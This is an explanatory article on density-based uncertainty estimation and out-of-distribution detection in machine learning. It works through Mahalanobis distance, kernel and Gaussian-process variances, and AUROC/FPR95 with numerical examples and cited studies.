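# Density-based uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection

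## What do density, uncertainty and out-of-distribution mean here?

Density-based uncertainty estimation methods judge how far to trust a machine-learning model's output by estimating how dense the training data are around the input. Inputs in sparse regions get high uncertainty scores. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Researchers often use the same score for both purposes, and some describe them as two views of a single task.

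Suppose an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a photograph of an airplane. Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class, and these probabilities must sum to 1. The classifier therefore has to divide all of the probability between "cat" and "dog", and it may give "dog" 0.99. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) makes the same point with a cactus and also describes the opposite case. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may yield 0.5 for each class, even though the network has clearly detected the features of both animals and could have given each 0.9 if the probabilities did not have to sum to 1. Confidence in an answer (the probability of the chosen label) is therefore different from familiarity of the input, and either can be high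 while the other is low.

Large networks show the same gap. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) compares average confidence on ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with confidence on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the classes the networks were trained to recognize. Both the ResNets (a standard type of image network) and the ensembles (groups of networks that pool their predictions) were more confident on ImageNet-O. This is only one test set, and its makers picked images that fool such networks, so the result shows that confidence can be higher on images from outside the trained classes, but not how often this happens.

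### Density is not probability

A probability density describes how probability spreads over a continuous quantity. Any single value has probability zero, but an interval can have positive probability, and the density at a point is the probability per unit of length around it. If a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the density is 2 throughout that interval, because a total probability of 1 is spread over half a unit. A density can therefore exceed 1, unlike a probability. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, plots two densities for inputs between 0 and 1 on an axis that runs up to 3.

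Density also depends on units. If adult heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the peak density is about 0.057 per centimetre, or 5.7 per metre, even though the heights are the same. The effect is much larger for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and recording each on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies every density by 255 to the power of 3,072, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

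A density value therefore means little on its own, so density-based scores compare points measured in the same units, usually on a logarithmic scale to keep the numbers manageable. The order of two points by density is guaranteed to stay the same only if a change of scale is uniform. Describing squares by their area instead of their side length, for example, stretches some regions more than others and can reverse the order.

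From here on, the training density p(x) is the density at the input x of the distribution that the training data came from. This function is unknown, so a method has to estimate it from the training examples.

### The density of the input and the probability of the output

The word "likelihood" can refer to two different quantities. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the density of the input, which it separates from the model's prediction given that input and describes as a guide to when one can trust the prediction. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence as the likelihood of a particular output. For a large language model (LLM), this would be p(y|x), the probability the model gives to its own answer, while the input density p(x) would describe how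 common prompts of that kind were in the training data.

The two are factors of one joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and an ordinary classifier learns only p(y|x). Bayes' theorem, which Bishop uses to interpret the outputs of a classifier, makes clear why the rarity of an input leaves no trace there:

P(C|x) = p(x|C) P(C) / p(x)

Here C is a class, P(C) is its overall frequency, and p(x|C) is the density of inputs within that class. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all classes. If one input's density is a million times lower than another's in every class, its numerator and denominator are both smaller by the same factor, so the two inputs have the same label probabilities.

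Bishop works this out for an input that is a single number x and two classes whose bell curves have equal width. The class probability is then 1/(1 + exp(−a)), where a is a linear function of x. For example, if cats are centered at −1 and dogs at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and there are equal numbers of each, then a = 2x.

| Input x | Training density p(x) | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
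| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 |

The density is highest at x = 0, where the two labels are equally likely, and nearly zero at x = 10, where the label is almost certain. The classifier's probabilities are exactly right if every input is a cat or a dog, but the airplane is neither.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data can reduce it. The university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and with an ImageNet photograph labelled only "desk" although "monitor" or "coffee mug" would fit too. More photographs of cluttered desks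 would still leave several labels plausible. The textbook's example of epistemic uncertainty is a self-driving car that learned mostly from daylight video and now has to drive at night.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) trained vision models on subsets of increasing size and tested them on both matching data and a different dataset. The results fit this division. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on test points far from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. A score based on p(x) can at best capture the epistemic part, because p(x) contains no information about labels or their ambiguity.

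Users mostly want to know whether the answer is wrong, which depends on both kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues call the combined uncertainty "predictive uncertainty" and consider splitting it into its two sources an unsolved problem. Many researchers do not attempt the split. Huang and colleagues cite a review in which 62% of the works on uncertainty estimation assessed only the total.

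### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The density of that other distribution, the foreign density q(x), is usually unknown. For the cat and dog classifier, a new photograph of a dog from the same source as the training pictures is in-distribution, and the airplane is OOD. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that whether an input is OOD does not depend on any model, whereas epistemic uncertainty depends on which models fit the training data. They expect epistemic uncertainty to be higher on OOD inputs and accept OOD detection as a stand-in test for epistemic uncertainty, but warn against treating the two as interchangeable.

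A shift in distribution can change the appearance of familiar classes or introduce new ones. If a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a pencil sketch of a dog and a photograph of an airplane both come from outside its training distribution. The sketch still has a correct label, which one might want the classifier to give, but the classifier should decline to label the airplane because neither class is correct. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of the task on new classes, in which the detector should find data that differ in meaning from the training data and for which the model should make no prediction. A detector that rejects every sketch does badly under this definition, though it would do well if OOD meant any data from another distribution.

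The neighbouring fields in the title of that survey differ mainly in their training data. Novelty detection starts from a clean set of normal examples and treats them as one class. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training set. In open-set recognition, the model learns some of the classes in a dataset and is then tested on all of them. Salehi and colleagues observe that researchers use the names interchangeably in practice.

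OOD inputs range from near to far, with no sharp line between the two. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, as a wolf resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, do not. For large language models, it is hard in practice to tell whether an input is OOD at all, because the training data are either secret or too vast to search. Huang and colleagues raise this difficulty about epistemic uncertainty in general.

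How closely two inputs resemble each other also depends on what one measures. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes nearly every number in the image but not its content. Density methods for neural networks therefore often work on features, the vector of numbers that a network computes for an input, usually taken just before its final layer. In the cat and dog network, one of these numbers might be higher when the animal has pointed ears. Salehi and colleagues note that an input can differ only slightly from the others in its pixels but a great deal in its features. When a method uses features, p(x) means the density of those features.

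### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly use two numbers to report how well an OOD detector works. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. Suppose three in-distribution dogs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD airplanes score 3 and 5. The airplane has the higher score in five of the six dog-airplane pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs as less unusual than in-distribution ones.

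FPR95 (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If the detector accepts 30 out of 100 airplanes at that threshold, the FPR95 is 30%.

Neither number depends on how common foreign inputs are in use, so both can make a detector look better than it is. If one picture in a thousand is an airplane, a threshold that accepts 95% of the cats and dogs rejects about fifty of them for every airplane it could catch. The two numbers also don't measure whether the classifier is right about the inputs the detector accepts. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces a case in which changing one seemingly unimportant word flipped a model's correct verdict of "negative sentiment" to "positive". A detector with a perfect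 AUROC could still miss every error like this.

### The claim that the two tasks are one

Huang and colleagues link the two tasks most directly in the OOD detection section of their October 2024 survey. They describe the Mahalanobis distance as a widely used OOD score. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, in units of the data's own spread. The further an input is from the nearest class, the higher the uncertainty and the more likely it is to be OOD. The survey also classifies this distance as a density-based method of estimating uncertainty. Both tasks involve finding points that differ from the training data. OOD detection treats these points as outliers, while density-based methods treat them as lying in "low-density regions, which correlate with higher uncertainty".

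"Correlate" is weaker than "equal", and Huang and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty and OOD detection complementary, so the wording allows the two to differ. But they also use "in other words" to move from inputs that deviate from the training data to inputs on which the model "typically exhibits high uncertainty". The classifier that assigns 0.99 to "dog" for an airplane does not fit that description. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, states the density rule directly. It estimates p(x) and considers inputs with sufficiently low density to be out-of-distribution. In its illustration, the cars and trucks of the training set are in dense regions and a deer is in a sparse one.

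The idea goes back at least to Bishop (1994), who wanted to make neural networks dependable enough for industrial use and saw novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, he investigated how an input's novelty relates to the output's reliability, and demonstrated a numerical measure of novelty on the task of monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines. According to Morningstar and colleagues, he used a one-sided threshold on the log density and successfully detected a fifth class after training on four. They suspect that this success was coincidental or partly due to the small inputs, which had only 16 numbers each.

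The claim raises three questions. Why should low training density make an answer uncertain, when p(x) contains no information about the answer? When does a density threshold pick out the same inputs as a test of where they came from? And does "outlier" mean the same thing as "point in a low-density region"?

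## Why should low density mean high uncertainty?

Where the training density p(x) is low, few training examples lie near an input, so a method that learns from nearby examples gives a less precise estimate. Most models also learn from distant examples, and for them the link between density and uncertainty depends on further assumptions.

### Averaging the neighbours

Suppose each training example pairs an input with a measured outcome, which is the true value f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The simplest way to estimate f at a new input x is to average the outcomes of the training examples in a small region around it. If the region has volume V, a random training example falls inside it with a probability of about p(x)·V, so about n·p(x)·V of the n examples do. The average of k independent measurements has variance σ²/k, and therefore

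variance of the estimate ≈ σ² / (n · p(x) · V)

With n = 10,000 and V = 0.01, a density of 1 gives about 100 neighbours and a typical error of σ/10. A density of 0.01 gives one neighbour on average and a typical error of σ, as large as the noise in a single measurement. At this lower density, the region also has a 37% chance of containing no training example, in which case the method cannot produce an estimate.

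This derivation assumes that f hardly changes within the region. A larger region contains more neighbours and so reduces the variance, but outcomes further away may differ systematically from f(x). This bias depends on the shape of f as well as on the data. The trade-off between bias and variance gets worse in many dimensions. Halving the width of a region in 10 dimensions divides its volume by 1,024, so one needs 1,024 times as much data to keep the same number of neighbours.

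Kernel regression replaces the hard edge of the region with weights that fall off with distance. Its classic form, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, takes a weighted average of the outcomes. *Adaptive Sampling for Deep Learning via Efficient Nonparametric Proxies* (2023) lists the conditions under which this estimate approaches the true value at each point. As n grows, the bandwidth h (the width over which the weights fall off) must shrink to zero, while n·h^d must grow without limit, where d is the number of dimensions. The first condition removes the bias, and the second ensures that the number of neighbours keeps growing.

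### From neighbours to a classifier's error rate

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use kernel regression to score a classifier's uncertainty. Let η(x) be the true probability that the label is "dog" rather than "cat". With many training examples, the error in the estimate of η(x) follows a bell curve with variance

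τ²(x) = C · σ²(x) / (n · p(x))

Here σ²(x) = η(x)(1 − η(x)) is the variance of the label itself, and C depends on the kernel and its bandwidth. If the kernel gives equal weight to everything inside a volume V and none outside it, C equals 1/V and the formula matches the one for local averaging.

The method, known as NUQ, adds two terms. The aleatoric term is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The epistemic term is 2√(2/π)·τ(x), about 1.6 times τ(x), and it bounds the average extra error that comes from estimating η(x) with limited data. With the same n and V as before, the formula gives these values:

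| Chance of "dog" | Training density | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The totals are approximate upper bounds on the error rate rather than probabilities, so they can exceed 1. The values at a density of 0.01 are rough, because a bell curve is a poor approximation for an average over one neighbour. In each pair of rows with the same label probability, the epistemic term is ten times larger at the lower density. But the first and last rows have the same total even though their densities differ by a factor of 100.

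Kotelevskii and colleagues apply NUQ to the features of a trained network and estimate all the quantities from an input's nearest neighbours. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the network's softmax confidence dropped only between the classes and stayed high far from the data. With 2,000 training points, NUQ gave similar results to DDU, another method based on feature density. With 200 points, DDU did not flag the unreliable area between the classes, but NUQ's total score still did.

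The estimates can fail for inputs far from the training data, where they matter most. If all of an input's nearest neighbours are labelled as dogs, the estimated label variance is zero, and the epistemic term, taken literally, is also zero, however far away those neighbours are.

The derivation also assumes that only the frequency of the inputs changes between training and use, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. This holds for a rare breed of dog but not for an airplane. The formula therefore explains why a classifier may be wrong about unusual cats and dogs, but it gives no error rate for an airplane.

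### A line through two clusters

Linear regression uses every training example for every prediction. If the noise has variance σ² and the true relationship is a straight line, the fitted value at x has variance

σ² (1/n + D²/(n − 1))

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of the training inputs. The first term comes from the uncertain height of the line at the mean, and the second from its uncertain slope, which matters more the further one moves away. If the inputs follow a single bell curve, D² rises as the density falls, so the variance is higher at inputs with lower density.

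Now suppose there are 100 training inputs, 50 at −5 and 50 at +5. The variance of the line is 0.02σ² at either cluster and 0.26σ² at 25. It is lowest at 0, where it is only 0.01σ², even though the nearest training inputs are 5 units away.

This is because the fitted line passes through the average outcome of each cluster, and each average has variance σ²/50 = 0.02σ². At 0, the line is halfway between the two averages, so their errors partly cancel, which halves the variance. At 25, the prediction is three times the right-hand average minus twice the left-hand one, which multiplies the variance by 9 + 4 = 13.

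This certainty is justified only if the true relationship is a line. If the true function is x², the outcomes average about 25 at both clusters, so the line predicts about 25 at 0, where the correct value is 0. A million more examples at −5 and +5 would bring the variance close to zero but leave the prediction just as wrong, because the formula accounts for uncertainty about which line fits best but not for the possibility that the function is not a line.

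### Gaussian processes and the width of a gap

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it doesn't require f to be a line. Its kernel k specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give the variance that remains at x after training on a set of inputs X:

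k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the variance before any data arrive, and the second is the reduction due to the training examples. The formula depends on the training inputs but not on their outcomes. The common RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), decreases with the distance between two inputs at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. Far from all the data, the second term therefore vanishes and the variance returns to its starting value.

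The table compares models on the two clusters. The noise variance is 1, and the Gaussian processes have a starting variance of 1. Local averaging uses a region that extends less than 5 units in each direction.

| Input x | Local averaging | Straight line | Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | Gaussian process, ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
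| 25 | no estimate | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

All four models agree at the cluster but disagree in the gap. With a length scale of 1, the Gaussian process is as uncertain at 0 as it would be with no data. With a length scale of 10, the function changes so slowly that the two clusters together nearly determine its value between them. The training density is the same in every column, so the difference comes entirely from each model's assumptions about the function between the data points.

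### When uncertainty follows density

For some flexible models, the link between low density and high uncertainty can be proved. The proof concerns leverage, which is how far the fitted value at a training point would move if the outcome at that point changed by one unit. In linear regression, the variance of the fitted value at a training point is σ² times its leverage. The same holds for a Gaussian process if the leverage comes from kernel ridge regression, which uses the same kernel and penalizes rough functions with strength λ.

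Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, compute the leverage at a point z by considering functions that equal 1 at z. They minimize the sum of the function's average squared value over the training distribution and a penalty for roughness. The leverage is 1 divided by the minimum. In a dense region, the function has to be a narrow spike, which has a high roughness penalty, because a wide bump would be large on much of the data. A wide, smooth bump in a sparse region overlaps with little data, so the minimum is lower and the leverage is higher.

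Their main example uses functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order s have finite average size, with s greater than d/2. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the leverage becomes proportional to

p(z)^(d/(2s) − 1)

The exponent is always negative, so lower density means higher leverage, but the strength of the effect varies a lot. With one variable and s = 1, a density 100 times lower raises the leverage tenfold. With ten variables and s = 6, the same drop raises it only about 2.2 times. As s grows relative to d, the exponent approaches −1, as in local averaging.

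The theorem applies only to kernels that depend on the difference between two inputs and are flexible enough to approximate almost any function, which rules out the straight line. It also describes a limit in which the whole training distribution is known. With a finite sample, the estimate is good only if the penalty does not shrink too fast as the amount of data grows. The theorem supports the density rule for flexible models with plenty of data, but it does not establish whether the rule holds for a particular neural network.

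### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Researchers usually argue that it can detect unfamiliar inputs because many weight settings fit the training data, and their predictions should agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning tested whether this is true when the Bayesian calculation is exact. They used the fact that a network with infinitely wide layers and suitable random weights is a Gaussian process, with a kernel that depends on the activation function.

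For training inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters, the kernels of common architectures produced uncertainties that did not reflect input density. Finite-width networks behaved consistently with this, so infinite width does not explain the result. The kernel of the ReLU activation depends on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them, so before training its variance grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are. A cosine activation gives a kernel with properties similar to the RBF kernel's.

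D'Angelo and Henning also describe a thought experiment in which a model can be only one of two functions, g or h, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region are enough to establish that g is correct, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even where the density is zero. The example is extreme, but prior knowledge has the same effect in ordinary models. An assumption that lets a model generalise well beyond its data also makes it more certain there. D'Angelo and Henning therefore argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict.

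Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, respond to such failures by building the density rule into the network. Their criterion requires the variance of a prediction to be proportional to the input's energy, which is its negative log density up to a constant. They take the idea from Bayesian linear regression, where the variance is a constant plus a multiple of the energy under a Gaussian centred at zero. Their conclusion that linear regression is more uncertain about improbable inputs holds if the inputs are roughly Gaussian. But if the inputs form clusters at −5 and +5, the energy under this Gaussian, and therefore the variance, is lowest at the origin, where there are no inputs.

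In a density uncertainty layer, each unit adds random noise to its output, with a variance that rises with the energy of the layer's input under a Gaussian fitted to that layer's inputs. The network learns the scale of the noise during training. On a toy regression problem with a gap around the origin, a two-layer network with these layers gave high uncertainty in the gap, while the comparison methods gave uncertainty that was either flat or collapsed there. A single Gaussian fitted to the original inputs would not achieve this, but the hidden units respond nonlinearly. An input in the gap can therefore produce a combination of activations that no training input produces, and the next layer can assign that combination a high energy.

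Park and Blei prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of a network's output is at least a constant times the total energy across its layers. They also report better uncertainty estimates and OOD detection than existing methods on standard benchmarks. But the layers are designed to give high uncertainty in gaps in the training data, which is useful only if predictions there are unreliable. If the true function is a straight line, for example, the extra uncertainty is unwarranted.

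### Distance between gradients

The link takes another form if one measures distance between training steps instead of between inputs. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, start from the gradient Δ of a network's output, which lists how much the output would change with each weight. They estimate the epistemic variance as

(1/n) Δᵀ F⁻¹ Δ

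where F is the average over the training data of the outer product of each example's training gradient with itself. A prediction is uncertain if it depends strongly on combinations of weights that the training data barely constrain.

When training has converged, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so their mean is zero and F is their covariance matrix. Without the factor 1/n, the expression is then exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance from Δ to the training gradients. Interpreting the formula as a Bayesian variance requires strong assumptions that typically do not hold for neural networks, whereas interpreting it as a distance requires only differentiability and convergence. However, the distance interpretation supports a weaker conclusion, because a large distance between gradients need not mean a large error.

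Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the value is large exactly when the input is out-of-distribution. This holds only if "distribution" refers to the gradients. For the line a + bx, the gradient with respect to a and b is (1, x), and the formula gives the same values as ordinary linear regression, 0.01σ² in the middle of the gap and 0.02σ² at the clusters. The value is not large in the middle, even though there are no training inputs there, because the gradient there is not unusual compared with the training gradients.

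They tested the method on a smaller version of GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, and on a second network. They trained the networks on weather data from 1979 to 2013 and used them to forecast quantities such as rainfall and wind power in 2018 to 2021. Ensembles of ten networks gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, but the new method gave similar results with a single gradient calculation. To save computation, the method ignored correlations between weights, so the test did not measure how well the full Mahalanobis distance would have done.

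### Sample size and random labels

The variances for local averaging, NUQ, linear regression and Delta Variances all shrink as the training set grows, but p(x) does not. At a density of 0.01 and a volume of 0.01, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples raises the expected number of neighbours from 1 to 100 and cuts the error from σ to σ/10. The score −log p(x) is 4.6 in both cases. It can still rank inputs for a single model, but the same threshold corresponds to very different errors in two models trained on different amounts of data.

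*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) blurs this difference. It labels p(y|x) aleatoric and p(x) epistemic, and points out that collecting new data around x can reduce the epistemic part. This is true if the data are collected specifically around x, because that changes the training distribution and raises p(x). But more data from the same source also reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though p(x) stays the same.

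Now suppose the label is the result of a fair coin toss. With 100 neighbours, the estimated chance of heads is typically off by 0.05, and with 10,000 neighbours by 0.005. A guess about the next toss is wrong half the time in both cases. This is why the coin-like input in the first row of the NUQ table has as much total uncertainty as a fairly predictable input at a hundredth of the density.

Results from medicine fit this pattern. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a classifier improves when it withholds its most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 means no better than withholding at random. For diagnoses from outpatient records, the Mahalanobis distance scored −0.06 and NUQ's epistemic term 0.05, compared with 0.40 for softmax confidence. A score that combined both kinds of uncertainty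 reached 0.47. For predicting deaths in hospital, the epistemic term scored 0.44 and softmax confidence 0.38. Ambiguous diagnoses would explain the two low scores on outpatient records, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

### The Mahalanobis distance as aleatoric uncertainty

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, November 2025) reverses the usual interpretation by using Mahalanobis distance to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The distance is taken from the mean of a single Gaussian fitted to the features of all the calibration images. The paper measures epistemic uncertainty by combining how well nearby examples surround the input, how many directions those examples spread out in, and how consistent the features are from one layer to the next.

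Their reason is that blur, poor lighting and partly hidden objects push an image's features away from the bulk of the data. More training data cannot restore what a blurred image has lost. They say the distance from the global Gaussian is sensitive to such damage "but not to coverage gaps".

The two-cluster example supports half of this claim. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has its peak in the gap, so the distance is small there despite the lack of data. But the distance is large for an input at 25, where there are also no data. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object and a blurred photograph of a familiar one can both have features far from the mean, so we cannot distinguish them by distance alone.

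The evidence comes mainly from MOT17, a collection of street videos for testing object tracking. In one video, the Mahalanobis score had a correlation of 0.48 with the error in the position of detected objects. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both cause errors, so this correlation doesn't show which one the score measures. Across 21,324 detections, the aleatoric and epistemic scores had a correlation of only 0.048. Kumar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two are independent, but they chose the weights of the epistemic score partly to reduce this correlation. Two scores can also be uncorrelated without either measuring the kind of uncertainty it is named after. A better test would be to add training images similar to those with high scores and check whether the errors on such images fall. If they do, the Mahalanobis distance measures at least some epistemic uncertainty.

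## How does the Mahalanobis distance measure density?

If the data follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in any number of dimensions), ranking inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is the same as ranking them by density. The rankings can differ if the data have another shape or there are too few examples to estimate the Gaussian well.

Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, developed the measure to compare populations, a problem he had met when studying skull measurements. For an input x with d features, the squared distance is

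D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the data, so x − μ gives the input's deviation from the mean in each feature. Σ is the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, rescales the deviations by the spread of the data and corrects for correlation between features. With a single feature, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the mean.

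The density of a Gaussian depends on x only through D²:

−log p(x) = D²/2 + ½ log|Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

The determinant |Σ| measures how large a volume the data spread over. The last two terms are the same for every input, so a larger distance always means a lower density. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) uses a more general condition, that the density has a single peak and keeps falling as D² grows. A larger distance then still means a lower density, but the density may fall faster or slower than a Gaussian's.

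Any invertible linear transformation of the features, such as converting centimetres to inches, changes Σ along with x, so D² and the ranking of inputs by density stay the same. A nonlinear transformation, such as taking logarithms, can change that ranking.

### Tall people with short arms

Suppose height and arm span have been standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One person is at (2, 2), tall with long arms, and another at (2, −2), tall with short arms. Both are 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance. For two standardised features with correlation r, the formula becomes

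D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

This gives (8 − 6.4)/0.36 = 4.4 for (2, 2) and (8 + 6.4)/0.36 = 40 for (2, −2). The density at (2, 2) is therefore e^(35.6/2), or about 50 million, times higher than at (2, −2), even though neither of the second person's measurements is remarkable on its own.

For Gaussian data, D² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d. With two features, 95% of the data have a D² below 5.99, so a threshold at that value accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). About 11% of people would have a larger D² than (2, 2), and about two in a billion would have a larger D² than (2, −2).

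These percentages depend on the Gaussian's thin tails. If the data follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same covariance, the two densities differ only by a factor of about 160. A threshold meant to reject one ordinary input in a million would reject about one in 150. D² still ranks inputs correctly, but the threshold has to come from data left out of the fit.

Another way to compute D² is to divide the squared distance along each axis of the data's ellipse by the variance in that direction and add the results. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal on which height and arm span rise together and 0.2 along the other diagonal. Both points have a squared distance of 8 from the mean, but they lie on different diagonals, so D² is 8/1.8 = 4.4 for the point on the first diagonal and 8/0.2 = 40 for the point on the other. The directions in which the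 data vary least therefore get the most weight, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out.

### One Gaussian per class

*MMDCP* (2025) notes that when the data contain several classes, a single Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the whole mixture, not from the centre of any class. Detectors for classifiers therefore usually fit one Gaussian per class and use the D² to the nearest class centre.

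If each class c has its own covariance Σ_c, inputs at the same Mahalanobis distance from different classes can have different densities, because the term ½ log|Σ_c| differs between classes. Suppose there are 2,000 features, and the standard deviation of each is 10% larger for dogs than for cats. An input at a given Mahalanobis distance from the dogs then has a density 1.1²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸³, times lower than an input at the same distance from the cats. A detector that uses only D² gives both inputs the same score.

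A tied covariance removes this difference by using a single Σ for all classes, computed from the pooled training examples after subtracting each example's class mean. All classes then have the same determinant, so the nearest class also gives the input the highest density. Pooling also provides more examples for estimating Σ, but if the classes differ in shape, the tied Gaussians describe them badly.

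Even with a tied covariance, the distance to the nearest class only approximates the total density p(x), which is the sum of the class densities weighted by class frequency. With K equally common classes, the approximation changes −log p(x) by at most log K. For ten classes, it can reverse the ranking of two inputs only if their D² values differ by less than 4.6. DDU, the feature-density method from the half-moons experiment, computes the full sum and gives each class its own covariance, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues.

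### The gap between two clusters

The Gaussian assumption matters most where the data have gaps. If the two equal clusters at −5 and +5 now each have a standard deviation of 1, a single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 0 and variance 26. The table compares its density with that of other estimators. The kernel estimates are averages over possible training sets. The nearest-neighbour estimate assumes 100 training inputs and divides 10/100 by the length of the interval needed to reach the ten nearest.

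| Estimator | Density at 0 (gap) | Density at 5 (cluster) | Density at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 0.078 | 0.048 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | practically 0 |
| Kernel estimate, width 1 | 0.0005 | 0.14 | practically 0 |
| Kernel estimate, width 5 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

The single Gaussian again peaks in the gap between the clusters. The mixture is correct there because the clusters are Gaussian and it has the right number of components.

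A kernel estimate places a small bump on every training input and averages them, so it assumes no particular shape for the data, but the bumps need a suitable width. At width 5, they overlap so much that the estimated density is again higher in the gap than in the clusters. The nearest-neighbour estimate adapts its width to the data, but its density falls slowly with distance. At 25, it is still about a fifth of the density in the gap.

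In *A Simple and Effective Method for Uncertainty Quantification and OOD Detection*, Ma, Colburn and Principe (2025) tested this trade-off on three intertwined spirals, each a separate class. DDU, which fits one Gaussian per spiral, did poorly, while a kernel estimate on the same network's features followed the spirals closely. In a test on images, they chose the kernel width that gave the highest AUROC. Choosing the width this way requires OOD examples, which a user may not have. When they applied the kernel estimate to raw pixels instead of features, performance dropped significantly, which they attribute to the number of dimensions.

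### Thousands of features, few examples

In practice, one has to estimate μ and Σ, and a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which a classifier has only a handful of examples per class. A covariance matrix estimated from n examples has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions. If there are more features than that, the estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse.

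Very small variances cause trouble too. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found directions with variances of about 10⁻¹² in the features of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. A deviation of only 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to D².

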